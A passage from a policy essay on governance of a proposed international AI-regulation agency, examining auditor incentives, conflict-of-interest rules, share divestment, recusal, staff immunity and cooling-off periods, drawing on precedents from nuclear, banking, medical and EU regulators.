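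Hadfield and Clark expect governments to prevent this by auditing the outcomes that private regulators achieve. That may work for fraud or road accidents, which happen often enough to count, and New York could check an inspection by retesting the car. It would not work for superintelligence, because a verifier that approved every training run might have a perfect record until one of those runs produced a superintelligence. The agency would have to create its own measurements, for instance by planting disguised violations and recording which verifiers caught them.

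An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing the terms on which auditors work can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two co-authors, describes what happened when the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Later the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors in this group became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

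The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also relied on a second measurement that could prove the first one wrong. An AI agency could use the Gujarat rules wherever it has a similar check, such as a count of chips or a record of the power they draw. Private firms could compete to build better instruments, and the agency would assign firms to data centres and pay them from a common fund. For judgements that nobody can repeat and check, such as whether a medical model is narrow enough to be exempt, competition between verifiers would mostly help developers find one who gives the answer they want.

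## Conflict-of-interest rules

Random assignment and a common fund would make auditors more honest, but that would do little good if the official who reads their reports owns shares in the audited company. Most regulators have rules about such holdings. The MIRI draft has none, so the agency would have to adopt rules from other regulators.

Many governments start from the OECD's 2003 *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, which distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. A division head who owns shares in a developer and rules on that developer's medical carve-out has an actual conflict. If the same person works in the agency's payroll office, the conflict is only potential, because it would arise after a transfer to the carve-out division. A conflict is apparent when outsiders have reason to suspect a stake that could sway the official, but the official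 doesn't have one, perhaps having sold the shares last month. A conflict is not in itself misconduct, but it becomes abuse of office if the official lets the shares decide the ruling.

International bodies disagree about whether the appearance of a conflict of interest should count as one. An annex to the *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest* (Rajab Sukayri, 2017), published by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, collects definitions from across the UN system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts private interests that merely "appear to interfere" with an official's work. The UN's general standards of conduct used to do the same, but the review notes that the current definition leaves appearances out. The IAEA's wording would suit a treaty between rivals better, because a Chinese official who suspected an American inspector of owning shares could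 not check, and the suspicion alone might hold up an approval.

### What each tool can reach

| Tool, from weakest to strongest | What it can reach | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the official reports the interest | Hidden shareholdings, past employers, research grants | The interest itself |
| Recusal: the official withdraws from a decision | Favours to one company | Decisions that affect the whole industry, and quiet advice to colleagues |
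| Divestment: the official gives up the interest, usually by selling it | Shares, options, paid side jobs | Friendships, habits of thought, hopes of a later job |
| Exclusion: the agency does not appoint the person, or removes them | Recent employment and company-funded research as well as shares | The agency's dependence on developers' knowledge, which it makes worse |

Disclosure is the most popular tool because it burdens officials the least. The OECD warns that registering an interest does not resolve the conflict, so someone has to read the form and decide what to do. Rules about officials' private interests also cannot stop a developer from sending the agency selective data or a government from lobbying for its companies.

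### Share bans at nuclear and banking regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on staff investments is the closest model for a treaty agency. Under its *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994), covered staff may not own securities on a list the Commission publishes at least once a year. The list includes reactor operators, reactor makers, the engineering firms that serve them, major fuel companies and the parent companies of all these. The ban extends to spouses and children under 18. It covers shares, bonds, options and "contingent" interests, which would probably include shares an employee has been promised but has not yet earned.

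NRC staff may not hold a listed security "in any amount" (NRC, 2025). New staff have 90 days to sell and must stay out of affected decisions until they do. The chairman can extend the deadline for hardship, and can also waive the ban. According to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*, someone who faces a large tax bill on the sale can get a certificate that postpones the tax. An international agency could not offer this by itself, since only a recruit's own government can postpone its taxes.

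For AI, an equivalent list would name frontier developers, chip makers, large data-centre owners and parent companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Ordinary savings would then create a conflict of interest. The NRC bans energy and utility funds with more than 25% of their assets in companies on its list, but it allows general funds because nuclear firms are a tiny part of the stock market. In late 2025, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An inspector with $400,000 in a fund that tracks the index would therefore have around $100,000 in those five companies. The agency could run a pension fund that excludes companies on the list and give new staff a year or two to move their savings into it.

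In the United States, it is a crime for a bank examiner to borrow from a bank that he or she examines, and for the bank to make the loan. Congress added exceptions in 2003 for credit cards and for mortgages on the examiner's main home, provided the terms are the same as for other customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also bars its covered staff from owning bank shares. The AI equivalent of a cheap loan is free computing time or free use of a model, which METR accepts from the companies it evaluates. An agency could make an exception like the one for mortgages and let its staff buy the same AI subscriptions as the public at the same price.

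The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, learned that it also had to control when officials trade. In 2021 the press found from annual disclosures that two presidents of regional Fed banks, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, had traded actively in 2020 while the Fed was rescuing the markets. Both left within weeks. The Fed's inspector general later found that they had not broken the law but thought the trades could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. Since 2022, senior officials may not buy individual shares. They must give 45 days' notice of any permitted trade, hold what they buy for at least a year and not trade during periods of market stress. An AI agency would need similar limits, because an official who knew that a threshold was about to be lowered could sell chip shares the day before.

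These rules need competent administration as much as sound principles. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* (2021) looked at 60 employees whom the share ban probably covered and found no ownership form on file for 51 of them. The auditors chose the 60 by judgement, so the result can't be generalised to the whole regulator, and a missing form does not mean that someone owned banned shares. But one employee had held banned shares for five years without knowing about the rule. The personnel office and the lawyers each thought the other was responsible for collecting forms when someone moved into a covered job. The NRC is a national regulator, and its rule was clear and more than 25 years old. A new agency hiring hundreds of people in its first months would probably do worse.

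### The staff rules of the existing inspectorates

The two international bodies that most resemble the proposed agency guard more strictly against influence from governments than from companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its staff swear not to take instructions from any government or other outside authority, must report attempts to make them disloyal, and need the Director-General's approval to accept any gift. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* also forbid staff from holding a financial interest in a business if their position would let them promote it or profit from it.

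An implementing rule weakens this. Staff must disclose a financial interest in any business they deal with officially, but owning shares does not count unless the holding gives "substantial control". If an AI agency copied this rule, a recruit who owned $4 million of shares in a developer worth $400 billion would not have to disclose them, because a 0.001% stake gives no control. The broader regulation might still forbid the holding, but the agency would have to find out about it some other way.

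The IAEA's staff regulations, *Estatuto del Personal del Organismo* (2002), ban activities incompatible with the job, require approval for gifts, and forbid staff to use inside information for private advantage, even after they leave. The duties in the regulations do not mention shares, but the IAEA's later ethics guide includes personal financial interests.

Both sets of rules were written when the main worry was that an inspector would be loyal to Moscow or Washington. Few nuclear inspectors held large investments in reactor companies when they joined, but many of the AI agency's best recruits would have most of their wealth in one of the companies they inspect.

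### Public, advance and confidential declarations

Scientific advisers usually keep their outside jobs, so the bodies they advise rely heavily on declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations on its website, where anyone can compare them with the funding notes on journal articles. The agency restricts what an expert may do according to how direct and recent the interest is.

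The World Health Organization asks experts to declare their interests before a meeting. Its staff then decide whether each expert may take part fully, partly or not at all. In 2010 the *BMJ* reported that scientists who had helped write the organisation's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu had also done paid work for makers of flu drugs, and that the organisation had not published these ties. An independent review the following year found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its decisions in the 2009 pandemic, but the secrecy had already damaged trust in those decisions.

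The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews conflict-of-interest declarations in confidence. It turns away people whose conflicts it cannot resolve, but may keep an expert whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict. It then makes the conflict public. Oweke points out that member states, meeting in plenary, control the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules, while the resolution that set up the UN's AI panel left open how that panel would get its own rules.

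The OECD suggests that senior officials should generally declare their interests publicly, while junior officials declare theirs to their managers. This division would suit the AI agency, but the MIRI draft would require the agency to share everything with both governments, including confidential declarations. If an inspector disclosed a large debt, two intelligence services might learn of it and could use it as leverage. The treaty would need an exception for staff finances.

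### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could study the jar up close sent them suggestions. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimates were accurate and others when the estimates were high.

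Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when estimates were high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed to the estimators. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who were not told about the incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to counter the discount they expected, and partly because a warning made bias feel fair. Estimators also found it hard to ignore a number they had heard.

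Later experiments on disclosure were more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

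Expert readers may ignore disclosures. Leslie John and colleagues ran a trial at a medical journal and reported it in the *BMJ* in 2019. Only some reviewers learned of the authors' conflicts of interest, and they rated the papers about the same as the other reviewers did.

The coin experiments involved strangers, small payments and a single meeting, whereas agency officials would work together for years and could check one another's past advice. Even so, given these results, an ethics officer rather than the conflicted expert should announce the conflict, and decision-makers should write down their own estimate before they hear the expert's. Disclosure forms would probably help most before appointment, when a candidate can still sell the shares.

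### A recruit with shares that are hard to sell

Suppose the agency wants to hire a leading researcher from a private frontier developer to run the division that sets thresholds. The researcher has $6 million of the developer's shares. $2 million of them have not vested, so the researcher will lose those by leaving before they vest. The researcher owns the other $4 million outright but can sell them only with the company's consent, perhaps once a year.

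If the researcher's unvested shares lapse on resignation, the conflict they create ends too, though the recruit gives up $2 million by joining. The danger is that the company lets the researcher keep them. US ethics rules address this risk. An official who received a special payment of more than $10,000 from an employer that knew of the coming government job must usually stay out of matters involving that employer for two years. The agency should forbid such payments and, if it badly wants the recruit, offer its own signing bonus.

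The $4 million in vested equity is harder to deal with. If a lenient threshold raised the company's value by 5%, the researcher would gain $200,000, a year's pay at the salary assumed earlier.

| Option | What it does to the $200,000 temptation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sale | Removes it | At a 25% discount the recruit loses $1 million, and the company can refuse consent |
| Blind trust | Leaves it until the trustee sells | The owner knows what went in |
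| Conversion to a fixed sum | Removes it if the cash comes at once | Someone has to set a fair price |
| Recusal | Leaves it, but keeps the owner out of the decision | The recruit cannot do the job |

A blind trust works because the trustee can sell the original assets and buy others without telling the owner. If the trustee cannot sell, the owner knows what is in the trust. US law therefore treats officials as having an interest in the original assets until the trustee has disposed of them or they are nearly worthless.

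Converting the researcher's shares to a fixed sum looks best. The company buys the shares back before the researcher starts work, and an independent valuer sets the price so that the company cannot disguise a gift as a purchase. The company must pay at once. If it promised to pay over ten years, the researcher would become its creditor, and a decision that cut its risk of bankruptcy by one percentage point could still be worth up to $40,000 to the researcher. The NRC's ban covers debts as well as shares for much the same reason.

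All of this depends on the developer's cooperation, so a developer could keep a critic out of the agency by refusing to let them sell their shares. The treaty should therefore require developers to buy back the shares of anyone the agency appoints. The NRC's 90-day deadline would be reasonable if developers had this duty, but not if a recruit had to wait for an annual sale.

### When recusal empties the room

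Recusal suits an occasional conflict. The OECD advises giving the official different duties if a conflict is likely to continue, and the conflicts of an AI agency's staff would continue for as long as they kept their shares.

Suppose four of a committee's twelve senior officials own shares in company A, three in company B and three in company C, and the other two come from universities. When company A asks for a medical carve-out, the four officials who own its shares leave, but six of the eight who remain own shares in A's rivals. Those six may want to deny A an advantage, or to approve the request because the companies they hold shares in plan to make the same one.

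When the committee decides whether to lower the general threshold, ten of its twelve members must leave. If its rules require seven members for a valid vote, it cannot decide and the threshold stays where it is, which developers would usually prefer. If the rules allow the remaining two to decide, developers need to persuade only those two.

American courts handle this problem with the "rule of necessity", which lets a conflicted judge sit when nobody else can. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1980 to hear a case about federal judges' pay, although every federal judge, including the justices, had a stake in the result. An agency that relied on the same principle would suspend its conflict rules for its most important decisions. It would do better to make all twelve sell their shares and reserve recusal for interests that nobody can sell, such as a former job at the company asking for an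 exemption.

Recusal also has to be complete. A division head who chose the analysts, framed the question and sets the analysts' salaries for next year still influences the decision after leaving the meeting. The OECD suggests withholding the relevant documents from the recused official as well.

### Ties that the rules handle badly

Checking staff shareholdings does not reveal friendships with people at developers. A rule could require staff to declare close friends there, but in a field this small the lists would be long, and the rule would depend on how "close" was defined. Openly admitting such ties, as METR does, is probably the most that anyone can expect for most staff. The agency could still avoid assigning an inspector to a case involving a former manager or flatmate.

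Conflict-of-interest rules do not correct for shared beliefs about AI risk. The IPCC's policy distinguishes bias from conflict of interest, so an expert who holds a strong view but would gain nothing from it has no conflict to declare. The agency should do the same, since otherwise it would have to exclude everyone who had thought hard about whether AI might kill people. But a committee whose members all believe that careful developers can manage the danger will make the same mistakes, even if none of them owns shares in an AI company. The remedy is to appoint members who disagree about the danger.

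A partner's job can create a bigger conflict of interest than shares. The NRC bans spouses, but not unmarried partners, from holding the securities on its list, and the list does not cover a spouse's salary. A couple who met as researchers at a developer might easily end up with one at the agency and the other still at the company, earning five times as much. The UN's AIDS programme asks designated staff to declare a spouse's job at a supplier, according to an example in the Joint Inspection Unit's annex. At an AI agency, declaring the job would not be enough if the official decided cases involving the partner's company. A ban on employing such people would exclude many good candidates because of their partners' jobs, so moving them to other companies' cases seems fairer, though this would not help with decisions about the general threshold.

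An official's hope of a future job is the hardest conflict of interest to regulate. The OECD treats negotiating with a new employer while still in office as a widely recognised conflict, and the AIDS programme's form covers such talks. But the patent examiners who favoured nearby law firms may not have been negotiating with any of them. Officials cannot declare job offers they have not received, so the agency would have to rely on limits on the jobs they can take after leaving.

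### Immunity, secondment and enforcement

A US official who takes part in a decision that affects their own shares can go to prison. Staff of international organisations normally have immunity from national courts for their official acts, so that a government cannot prosecute an inspector for an unwelcome report. That immunity is essential for inspectors in a hostile country, but it would also protect an inspector who approved an exemption to raise the value of their own shares.

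Officials' immunity at the OPCW and the IAEA exists for the organisation's benefit, not the individual's, and the organisation can waive it. The Director-General decides whether to do so, after consulting the governing body where appropriate. At the IAEA, only the Board of Governors can waive the Director-General's own immunity. Under the MIRI draft, the equivalent body would be the Executive Council, where the United States or China could protect a Director-General of its own nationality from prosecution. The treaty could avoid this by stating that immunity never covers undeclared financial interests.

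Without courts to enforce its rules, the agency would depend on dismissal. The IAEA's regulations allow the Director-General to dismiss staff who lack integrity, or who deliberately hid a fact that would have prevented their appointment, once a joint disciplinary board has considered the case. Hiding a shareholding would be grounds for dismissal under such a rule if the agency had asked about it. Losing a $200,000 salary would not deter somebody with $4 million at stake, so the rules should also require the official to hand over any profit.

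Someone would first have to discover the financial holding, and international organisations are bad at this. Sukayri found that personal conflicts were well covered in theory, but the ethics staff who run the UN's disclosure systems were not convinced that the systems served their purpose or justified their cost. Several years later, the Joint Inspection Unit (2022) still called the checking of financial disclosure statements unsatisfactory. It also found that organisations were not properly reviewing ethics officers' own statements.

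An AI agency could check for the largest financial stakes more easily, because private companies know who owns their shares and who is waiting for shares to vest. The treaty could require developers to supply lists of these people every year, and one clerk could compare them with the staff list in an afternoon. This would miss shares held through relatives or shell companies, but it would catch honest mistakes like those the NRC's auditors found.

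A seconded official works for the organisation for a few years while keeping a job at home, which creates a tie that selling assets cannot end. The IAEA's regulations permit secondment, and an older IAEA document, *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), let the organisation reimburse the home employer for maintaining the official's pension and health insurance. Seconded officials have sworn to ignore outside instructions, but their careers still depend on their home employers.

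The case of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen on secondment to the UN, shows how strong that dependence can be. In 1983 Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN let his contract expire that December, although his superiors had praised his work and wanted to keep him. Its staff tribunal upheld the decision, partly because the post had depended on an agreement with Moscow, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to fault the tribunal. A Chinese or American inspector on loan to the AI agency would know that keeping the job could depend on staying in their government's favor, even if that government never gave them instructions.

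Scher and colleagues want the two governments to watch each other, so some national loyalty among inspectors is part of their design. Borrowing staff from companies has no such justification, and the agency should ban it. Direct hires on contracts that their home governments cannot end would be safer for the divisions that set thresholds and define exemptions.

### Experts who may speak but not vote

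The agency should be stricter about what its officials own now than about what they used to own. The usual objection to strict rules is that they drive away the people who know most, and the OECD accepts that too strict an approach may deter some people from public office altogether. In AI the loss could be severe. If 500 people understand the largest training runs and 450 of them have owned shares in a developer, an agency that rejects anyone who has ever owned them can choose from only 50. A rule that makes recruits sell their shares leaves all 500 eligible, although some will refuse.

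Evidence from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests that excluding advisers with conflicts of interest changes few decisions. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but recusals were rare. Excluding these advisers' votes would have made the results less favourable to the drugs on average, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

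Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 committee members and found that those with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review tended to vote for it. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such tendency. This suggests that ties to several developers may be less of a concern when a committee decides on one developer's exemption. They could still bias a vote on the threshold, because all the developers may want the same outcome.

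When a conflict of interest would otherwise exclude an expert, the European Medicines Agency can invite them as an "expert witness", who gives information and answers questions but takes no part in the final discussion or the vote. An AI agency could do the same with researchers who still work for developers, without asking them to sell their financial holdings.

A witness can still decide the outcome if nobody on the committee can challenge the testimony. The agency would need at least a few voting members with recent experience of large training runs, so it should buy out their shares. It could also call witnesses from rival companies and give them all the same written questions.

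## Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which a person who moves between the agency and industry may not take certain jobs or handle certain matters. Inspectors can sell their shares before starting work, but they may still hope for a better job in industry, and a cooling-off period makes that prospect less attractive. Governments use the term for four different rules, so a treaty that promised "a two-year cooling-off period" without specifying the rule would leave unclear which restrictions applied.

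| Rule | Example | What it can stop | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ban: a former official may not work for certain companies | Senior US bank examiners, for one year | Some leniency towards a likely employer, and the use of fresh inside knowledge | Jobs that start when the ban ends, and jobs at companies it does not cover |
| Contact ban: a former official may work for a company but not approach the old agency | The best-paid US federal officials, for one year | Open lobbying of former colleagues | Advice behind the scenes |
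| Matter ban: a former official may not represent anyone in a case he or she worked on | US federal officials, permanently | Changing sides in the middle of a case | Every new case |
| Recruit bar: a new official may not decide matters involving a recent employer | US federal officials, usually for one year | Favours to the old employer | Habits of thought, and decisions that affect every company |

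A contact ban still allows former officials to advise their new employers on dealing with the agency. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a lawyer who leaves the SEC for a firm that defends clients against it. For a year, the lawyer may not write to SEC staff or sit in on colleagues' meetings with them, but may tell those colleagues what to say. Under a similar ban, a former official of the AI agency could spend the year drafting a developer's application for a medical carve-out, as long as someone else submitted it.

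Only a job ban does much to discourage officials from being lenient while they are still at the agency. Under a contact or matter ban, a company can still reward a lenient official with a job the day after they leave. Even a job ban only delays the reward, and no cooling-off rule affects officials who would be lenient anyway because they have always shared the industry's views.

### The bank examiner's year

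The US cooling-off period for bank examiners came out of a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which held accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A Senate subcommittee reported in July 2004 that the examiner in charge of Riggs had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, and had told colleagues to keep papers about the Pinochet accounts out of the regulator's electronic files. The examiner retired in 2002 and took a senior job at Riggs. The examiner denied acting improperly.

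The subcommittee found that the former examiner had attended meetings between Riggs and the regulator despite a matter ban that already applied to the move. Congress responded in December 2004 by temporarily barring senior examiners from taking such jobs. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) sets out the rules that four banking regulators adopted to apply this ban. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank he or she examined, or from certain related companies.

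The ban is narrow, covering only people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. The Federal Reserve's version, in the eCFR's *What special post-employment restrictions apply to senior examiners?*, also requires the work to be a substantial part of the person's duties and to involve routine dealings with the bank's staff. The ban would not apply to an examiner who moved to other duties eleven months before resigning, or to one who joined a rival of the bank.

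Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the authorities can remove a violator from the new job and ban the person from the company's affairs for up to five years. The head of the regulator can also waive the restriction, case by case, by certifying in writing that the waiver will not harm the integrity of bank supervision.

An AI agency could use this model for resident inspectors, who would each deal mainly with one developer. It would not cover the officials who set thresholds, because they don't examine developers, even though their decisions affect all of them. The ban for these officials would need to cover all frontier developers.

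### Rules that bind the employer, and rules with pay

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the accounting firm rather than the employee who leaves it for a company it audits. The firm may not audit the company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on its audit for the firm within the year before the current audit began. A company that wants to hire a member of its audit team for one of these jobs must therefore either wait a year or find another accounting firm.

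Copying this rule directly would be much harsher for AI developers, because they cannot switch to another treaty agency. A developer that hired the official who ruled on its training runs would receive no new approvals for a year. That would probably deter the hire, but it would also delay lawful work by people who had no part in the hiring, so a fine might be better when a developer hires junior agency staff.

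The European Central Bank, which has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, varies its cooling-off periods by job. Under staff rules it adopted in 2015, a senior supervisor must wait a year before joining a bank he or she supervised. Junior staff wait less, as do people joining a competitor of a bank they supervised. Those who cannot find other suitable work in the meantime can receive an allowance worth most of their old salary. Varying the wait fits the advice on CLS Blue Sky Blog that limits should depend on the agency a person leaves and the role they take in the private sector. The new role matters because an AI lab would gain little from a former inspector's past work if it hired the inspector to run its payroll system.

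### Adam Farkas and the bank lobby

A regulator may have the power to forbid an official's move to industry and not use it. Adam Farkas was executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write and harmonise banking rules for the European Union. In 2019 he accepted a job as head of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group whose members are mainly large international banks.

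EU staff rules require officials to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the last three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. The EBA agreed that the potential conflict was "very significant", but it gave weight to Farkas's right to work and chose conditions:

- no lobbying of EBA staff, or professional contact with them, for two years after joining AFME;
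- no help to AFME or its members for 18 months on topics directly linked to Farkas's last three years of work;
- no disclosure or use of confidential information, ever.

These restrictions went well beyond the standard one-year lobbying ban. Change Finance, a coalition of civil society groups, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman ruled in May 2020 that the EBA should have forbidden the move and wrote that if this one did not justify a ban, "no move would".

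The reasoning applies to any contact ban. The EBA could not monitor what Farkas said inside AFME, and no one could detect whether he advised its staff on how to lobby. Even if he honestly tried to keep secrets, what he knew from running the regulator would still influence decisions at AFME. On the right to work, Change Finance argued persuasively that a refusal would have ruled out only one problematic job.

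The timing was also a problem. A recruitment firm first approached Farkas on 18 April 2019, interviews followed from May to July, and Farkas told the EBA's chairperson on 1 August. During those fifteen weeks Farkas stayed in charge and worked on how the EU should apply the latest Basel standards, which include the floor on banks' use of their own risk models. The EBA argued that Farkas's tasks in that period created no risk of a conflict. The EBA then took until 23 September to cut off Farkas's access to confidential information, although Farkas was on leave for three weeks of that time and gave up regulatory work on returning. The Ombudsman also called this delay maladministration.

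There is no finding that Farkas favoured the banks. But a cooling-off period that starts on the last day at work does not cover the weeks when an official is hoping for a particular job. The agency should require staff to report the first serious contact from a developer about a job, and should end their access to that developer's files the same day.

By the time the Ombudsman ruled, the EBA could no longer withdraw its permission, but it accepted the recommendations. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Banking Authority (EBA) handled the move* (2020), the EBA now intends to forbid some moves by senior staff and to suspend access for anyone it knows is leaving for the private sector. The Ombudsman had suggested that the bans on moves could last two years.

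### Japan's no-return rule

After the Fukushima disaster, Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials used to rotate between the two, so a strict regulator could soon be working for people who wanted the industry to grow. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's official outline of the 2012 bill, *原子力規制委員会設置法案要綱*, therefore bars the new regulator's junior and senior staff from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear energy, a restriction known as the "no-return" rule.

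The rule has no end date, which makes it much stricter than a cooling-off period, but it applies to moves within government. A separate clause calls for limits on later jobs outside government that would make the public doubt the regulator's fairness.

The outline also allows exceptions in the first five years for unavoidable reasons, such as a person's motivation and aptitude. Parliament saw a danger in this, and its accompanying resolution (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *原子力規制委員会設置等に関する件*) asks the government to follow the spirit of the rule as far as possible from the start. Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun (*METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*) that the rule would at first bind only seven senior officials out of 485 staff. A new regulator needs experienced people quickly, and few of them will join if they can never return to their previous employers.

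The rule does not restrict where staff come from. In 2022, Japanese newspapers reported that former officials of the economy ministry had taken all three of the regulator's top staff posts. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, found that the licensing departments also had staff on loan from regulated companies and their subcontractors. They are not allowed to work on their own company's cases, and they are a small share of the regulator's 1,064 employees, but their number has grown considerably since 2012. A loaned employee who will return to a power company next year has a much firmer job prospect than an examiner who hopes for an offer.

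The regulator can be strict about small breaches. In 2017 it announced that a junior researcher on loan from a national institute had broken the rules on job-seeking. The institute had already agreed to take the researcher back, but told the researcher to apply for a better post there before the loan ended, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *再就職等規制違反行為に関する件について* (2017). The researcher was reprimanded for sending in a CV too early, yet Japan's rules allow power company staff to work in nuclear licensing.

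An AI treaty would face the same two problems. The United States and China both want their AI industries to succeed, so an inspector who expects to return to a ministry of commerce has a reason to please it. A no-return rule for the divisions that set thresholds would remove that reason, but the agency would have to apply it from its first day, when recruiting is hardest.

### Evidence from federal pay records

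Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a pay threshold to study how much officials care about these restrictions. Senior US officials face a one-year contact ban and a one-year ban on advising foreign governments only if their basic pay reaches a set level, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to keep a future lobbying job open can avoid both bans by earning slightly less.

Many officials apparently keep their pay below the cutoff at which cooling-off rules apply. In nearly 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusual clusters just below the cutoff at 33 agencies, including the SEC and other financial regulators. They estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 a year. The 49% can plausibly apply only to staff near the cutoff, because just 4.3% of the employees they could track at those agencies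 were ever within $5,000 below it.

The SEC was exempt from the contact ban until April 2014, and the cluster there appeared only after the exemption ended. Elsewhere, people in the cluster behaved as if they planned to leave. They had earned more promotions than their colleagues but took fewer as they neared the cutoff. Those who left government were more than twice as likely as other leavers to become lobbyists, though very few people in either group did.

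The ban also seems to have changed how SEC lawyers worked. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 lawyers paid within $5,000 of the cutoff, in the four years before and after the change. Before 2014, those above and below it brought about the same number of cases. Afterwards, the lawyers above the cutoff, who now faced the ban, became more active than those below it, bringing more fraud cases and more cases that defendants contested. This suggests that officials become stricter when outside jobs become less attractive. Insurance commissioners also became stricter when American states tightened the limits on their later jobs.

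However, lawyers could choose which side of the cutoff to be on, which weakens the comparison. By the later period, 94% of those near the cutoff were below it. The few who stayed above may have been people who never planned to leave and would have worked hard anyway.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a mathematical model of an official's career to predict the effects of other policies.

| Policy | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
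|---|---|---|
| Extend the ban from one year to two | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Double the expected cost to an official of being lenient | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Much of the advantage that the table shows for closer monitoring of staff over cooling-off periods comes from the model's assumptions. Suppose leniency of amount *l* adds *bl* to an official's expected career earnings and brings an expected punishment of ½γ*l*². The official's best choice is then *l* = *b*/γ, so doubling γ halves leniency whatever the data. The model also treats a one-year ban as the loss of one year from the rest of a career. For an official with 25 working years left, that is 4%, too little to change behaviour much. Officials can also avoid the ban altogether by turning down a pay rise.

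The estimates also changed considerably as the research developed. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from Drexel LeBow dated April 2023, reports clusters at 13 agencies and estimates that ending the ban would increase leniency by almost 3%. In their July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found clusters at 35 agencies and estimated the increase at 1.3%. Both estimates show leniency rising, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size.

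A restriction that begins at a certain salary or grade gives people a reason to stay just below that level. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) warn in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* that a stricter ban would lead to more of this avoidance. An AI agency should base its bans on the decisions staff make in their jobs, so that nobody can escape a ban by declining a promotion.

### Other evidence, on jobs and recruitment

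Cooling-off rules can push hiring elsewhere. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite Cain and Drutman (2014), who studied a one-year lobbying ban that Congress placed on some of its staff in 2007. Fewer of the covered staff became lobbyists, but demand rose for staff the ban did not cover. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators did not significantly reduce their moves into lobbying.

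State electricity regulators in the United States are a closer comparison for an AI agency. Research found that restricting their later jobs temporarily lowered electricity prices for industrial customers but had no effect on prices for homes or shops. Commissioners in states with these restrictions also served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private work afterwards, which may mean that the job attracted weaker candidates.

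Evidence from elections is similar. The Public Affairs Council's *What Revolving Door Laws Really Accomplish* describes a Boston University study of state laws that restrict politicians' later careers. After such laws passed, fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures, and sitting members became less likely to leave. But politicians have different motives from engineers, and no study has measured how many AI researchers would turn down a public job because of a cooling-off period.

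Waivers also weaken these rules, though researchers have studied them less. The SEC's exemption lasted ten years and covered most of its staff. It began because a general pay rise would have brought many of them under the ban. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* traces the stricter pledges that American presidents required of their own appointees from 2009 to 2021. President Trump's 2017 pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but he released all of them from it when he left office in January 2021. Under the AI treaty, a waiver should require the consent of both governments and a published reason.

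### What a two-year ban would cost

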